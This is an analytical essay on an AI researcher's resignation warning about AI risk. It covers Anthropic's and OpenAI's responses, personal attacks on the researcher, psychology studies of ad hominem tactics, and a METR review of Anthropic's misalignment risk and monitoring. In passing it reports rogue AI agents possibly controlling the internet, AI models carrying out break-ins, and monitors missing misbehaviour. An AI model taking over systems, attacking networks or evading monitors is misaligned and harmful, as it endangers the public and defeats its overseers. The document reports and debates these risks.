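Amodei's other interviews that weekend were consistent with this. He called the speed of AI progress a "warning sign that we need to slow down" in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he said that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks. That goes further than Coxon, who had written only that executives choose their words to sound sensible. It is also hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's statement that Anthropic had always been transparent, unless Amodei meant other companies.

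The two men disagreed about what to do.

| Question | Coxon | Amodei in September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How urgent is the danger? | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Groups of rogue AI agents might control the internet within six months |
| What should slow down? | Possibly everything, through a temporary ban on making models more capable | The pace of progress, but this "does not mean halting model training" |
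| Who should decide? | Not "a private company's Slack" | Anthropic would set its own pace and invite outside evaluators to watch |
| Should people who see the danger keep building? | He left, and asked other researchers to "call for different conditions" | Yes, more slowly |

The warning about rogue agents comes from CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. In a passage quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), Amodei wrote that if slowing down gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models became critically capable, they could use the time to greatly reduce the risk.

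They disagree mainly about whether a careful company makes the world safer by staying at the front. Amodei's side can argue that if Anthropic stopped, its competitors would reach the same point slightly later, and nobody at the front would be doing as much safety research. Coxon's side can respond that every company can justify itself with the same argument, and that each company's new models push the others to hurry. Coxon thought companies should accept the race only if they had "extraordinary confidence" that nothing better was possible.

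Later events partly support both Anthropic and Coxon. Anthropic assumes that competitors won't hold back, but more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July, and the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed Amodei's call in September. Coordination between American companies therefore looked more feasible than Anthropic assumes. But the companies had reached no binding agreement, and Chinese developers were not part of the discussion. Coxon himself doubted that the world was on track to prevent a global race.

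paddo concluded that agreeing with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". That was a fair description five days after the thread, but Amodei's position then moved. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he called for a law that would let the government block risky training. It would also make companies wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This partly meets Coxon's objection that private companies were deciding for everyone. Amodei still opposes a general pause, so they remain far apart on a ban.

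### OpenAI's response

Coxon had spent most of his career at OpenAI, but the company declined to comment to three news outlets, according to paddo, so his charge that many of its staff had not grasped the stakes is unanswered. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the July letter, which is some evidence against the charge, but the company has thousands of staff, and many of them could still be complacent.

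Two members of OpenAI's safety staff wrote in a personal capacity that AI companies should slow down. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, had reached that view independently. He is often counted among those who agreed with Coxon, but his blog post in favour of slowing down appeared on 6 September, two days before the thread. Nolan reports that Pachocki called it risky to race towards AI that builds improved versions of itself, and supported binding rules as well as voluntary restraint.

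The company's actions at the time fitted Coxon's description of a race. On the day he resigned, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model. A month later it had stopped training its most advanced models because of safety problems. It attributed that decision to its own test results, not to anything Coxon had written.

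### The attacks on Coxon

Critics soon questioned Coxon's background. In *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Bolt (2026) wrote that the story had become "a lot more complicated". Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who founded SingularityNET, and others cited Coxon's earlier ties to AI safety groups and to effective altruism, a movement that uses estimates of impact to guide donations and career choices. Other critics said he had barely worked at Anthropic, or that he had planned the thread with campaigners and the press.

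No current employee of Anthropic or OpenAI appears to have joined in. A remark calling the thread "outlandish" circulated online, attributed to Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, but paddo found no original source for it.

**Tenure.** Coxon wrote that he had spent three years "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", which was accurate but easy to misread. Fortune's headline on the Associated Press story wrongly gave him three years at Anthropic alone. He told Mills that he had been there for four months and had left two months before any of his shares would have vested, which fits Anthropic's rule that staff must stay six months before any vest. The Daily Caller reported that he had joined in July, which would mean ten weeks at most, and some critics said six weeks. His employment contract would show when he started.

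Coxon's short stay is relevant to what he wrote about Anthropic's culture. Even four months is little time to learn how a company weighs safety against speed, and he worked on pretraining, not alignment. Like Facebook's points about Frances Haugen's limited access, the objection matters most where a claim depends on the critic's own word. But Hubinger and Marks, who lead safety teams at Anthropic, independently confirmed what Coxon had written about his colleagues' beliefs. His three years in the industry also gave him a reasonable basis for comparing the two companies.

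Coxon forfeited all his Anthropic shares by leaving early. Nobody has reported how many he would have received, but Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. He told Mills, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," which is a good answer to anyone who thought his thread was a disguised advertisement.

Coxon's finances suggest that he meant what he wrote. He still owns shares in OpenAI, which gave him a possible reason to hurt its main competitor, but he criticised OpenAI just as harshly, and the ban he suggested would probably reduce the value of both companies. If his remaining shares influenced him at all, they more likely gave him a reason to stay quiet.

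*The Wall Street Journal* published an exclusive story quoting Coxon 18 minutes before he posted his thread, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. He had therefore spoken to at least one reporter in advance, and he may have told allies too. This suggests that he planned the thread, but it has no bearing on whether the content was true. Companies also routinely brief reporters before an announcement. As paddo observes, Amodei's own essay had a coordinated launch in which four chief executives featured in a single news cycle.

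The charge about effective altruism deserves more attention than the others because it could affect how much anyone should infer from the resignation. If Coxon already believed before he joined Anthropic that AI would probably kill everyone, outsiders can learn little from his resignation about what he found there. Many AI safety researchers also share friends, funders and reading lists, so similar risk estimates from several of them are weaker evidence than similar estimates from people without those ties.

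But prior beliefs don't affect all his claims equally. He wrote that the people building AI fear it, which can be true whether or not they got that fear from effective altruists. A movement's promoting a belief also doesn't make the belief false. The specific allegations, about fellowships that may have funded him, are thin, and nobody seems to have answered them, so they remain untested.

Forlini (2026) also criticized Coxon for failing to say what people were supposed to do. The criticism is too strong, since he had suggested agreements between companies and a temporary ban. But his proposal was vague, because he did not explain who would enforce a ban, what it would cover or when it would end.

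### Do personal attacks work?

Barnes, Johnston, MacKenzie and colleagues ran two experiments on how attacks like these affect readers, with 439 college students and 199 other adults (*The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*, PLOS ONE, 2018). The participants read scientific claims and rated their attitudes towards them. Each claim came with an attack on its evidence, an attack on the scientist, or both.

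Attacking a scientist could reduce support for their claim about as much as attacking the evidence. Alleging a conflict of interest did roughly as much damage as alleging fraud, and much more than criticizing the scientist's schooling or general carefulness. A company trying to discredit a former employee would therefore probably do better to question their motives than their seniority, although Facebook began by questioning Haugen's seniority.

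A conflict of interest is sometimes a good reason to doubt a claim, so the participants weren't necessarily irrational. They had only a few sentences about a scientist they had never heard of, and they couldn't check the data.

Harsey and Freyd (2020), in *Deny, Attack, and Reverse Victim and Offender (DARVO)*, studied a more aggressive tactic, in which an accused person denies the accusation, attacks the accuser and claims to be the real victim. In their first experiment, 316 university students read accounts of violence between two people. Those who read accounts in which the accused used this tactic found the victim less believable and more to blame, and the accused less responsible. In the second, with 360 students, those who had first learned about the tactic found the accused less believable than those who hadn't.

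These results apply only partly to AI companies. Readers may judge a corporation differently from a violent partner, and participants gave their opinions immediately, without days of further news. The accused in Harsey and Freyd's stories was guilty, but a falsely accused company may also deny the accusation, question the accuser and complain of unfair treatment. Readers who learn to distrust that pattern could therefore disbelieve a true denial. Meta's response to Sarah Wynn-Williams resembles the tactic more closely than anything Anthropic did, since Meta denied her claims, called her behaviour toxic and presented itself as the victim of defamation.

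Coxon's case also differs from both studies because people inside the accused company backed him. Neither team tested how well a personal attack works when the critic's colleagues have already confirmed part of the claim. Such an attack is probably much less persuasive, but nobody has measured how the attacks on Coxon changed readers' minds.

### How Anthropic treated Mrinank Sharma

Seven months before Coxon left, Anthropic responded more defensively to a similar warning. Mrinank Sharma, the head of its Safeguards Research team according to Scripps News, resigned in February 2026 and published a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, at Anthropic and elsewhere, how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions".

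Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's work, and added that he was not its head of safety or in charge of its wider safeguards. This reply was about Sharma himself, though it was mild, and it usefully corrected anyone who thought the company's most senior safety official had quit. But it did not address the point of his letter, because someone who leads one research team can still see whether a company's values are guiding its decisions.

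Sharma gave Anthropic less to agree with than Coxon did. He wrote about several global crises, not only AI, and gave no example of a decision in which Anthropic had ignored its values, whereas Coxon made claims that colleagues could confirm in a sentence. By September, AI models, including some of Anthropic's, had also carried out a series of break-ins, which made it harder to dismiss anyone who was worried.

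Publicity may explain much of the difference too. Lichtenberg reports that Sharma's letter reached about 1 million views in two days, while Coxon's thread passed 100 million within days. Jan Leike's similar thread about OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg points out that a large audience is little evidence that a warning is true, because people often believe a claim more readily once they keep hearing it. He thinks timing helped Coxon, since American opinion had turned against data centres earlier that year. But while a chief executive can leave a letter with a million readers to the press office, he can't easily ignore a thread that has senators calling for action. Ted Cruz and Bernie Sanders both responded to Coxon's thread within about two days.

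### Did agreement answer the criticism?

Amodei's agreement settled Coxon's claim that senior people at Anthropic think their technology could kill very large numbers of people. Whether the company is right to keep building that technology is still unsettled, and on that question its actions since September matter more than anything it said to reporters.

Anthropic kept at least part of its promise about evaluators. On 15 October it announced that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. This is more than OpenAI gave its outside assessors in November. Anthropic also kept releasing stronger models, including Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The releases were consistent with Amodei's essay, in which he had said that pacing would not mean stopping, but they probably did not reassure Coxon.

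METR provided the best outside check on the spokesperson's claim about strong safeguards. On 20 October it published a review of Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misaligned behaviour. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

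That finding supports Hubinger, who had said current models posed little risk and the danger would come from much stronger ones. It reflects less well on the official statement, because if limited ability is what keeps the risk low, the risk will grow as Anthropic improves its models unless the safeguards improve too. METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

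The review also weakens the claim that Anthropic had always been transparent. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good security reasons for withholding the examples, because details of what monitors miss could help someone evade detection, but the public still saw a more favourable picture than METR did. METR did not compare Anthropic with other companies, so the claim to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" is untested.

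On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The organisers complained mainly that Anthropic warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that it had dropped its commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that the signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

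The number of signatures is weak evidence, partly because the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they can't all have had the same objection. The two complaints are better supported. Anthropic did drop the commitments, and Amodei had acknowledged in his September essay that work towards recursive self-improvement was under way, "including at Anthropic". The company's usual defence is that someone less careful would otherwise get there first. Coxon had already described that defence accurately in his thread and explained why he rejected it, so repeating it could not answer him. Anthropic could give a firmer answer by holding back a valuable model while a competitor went ahead, or by entering a binding agreement that prevented both companies from going ahead.
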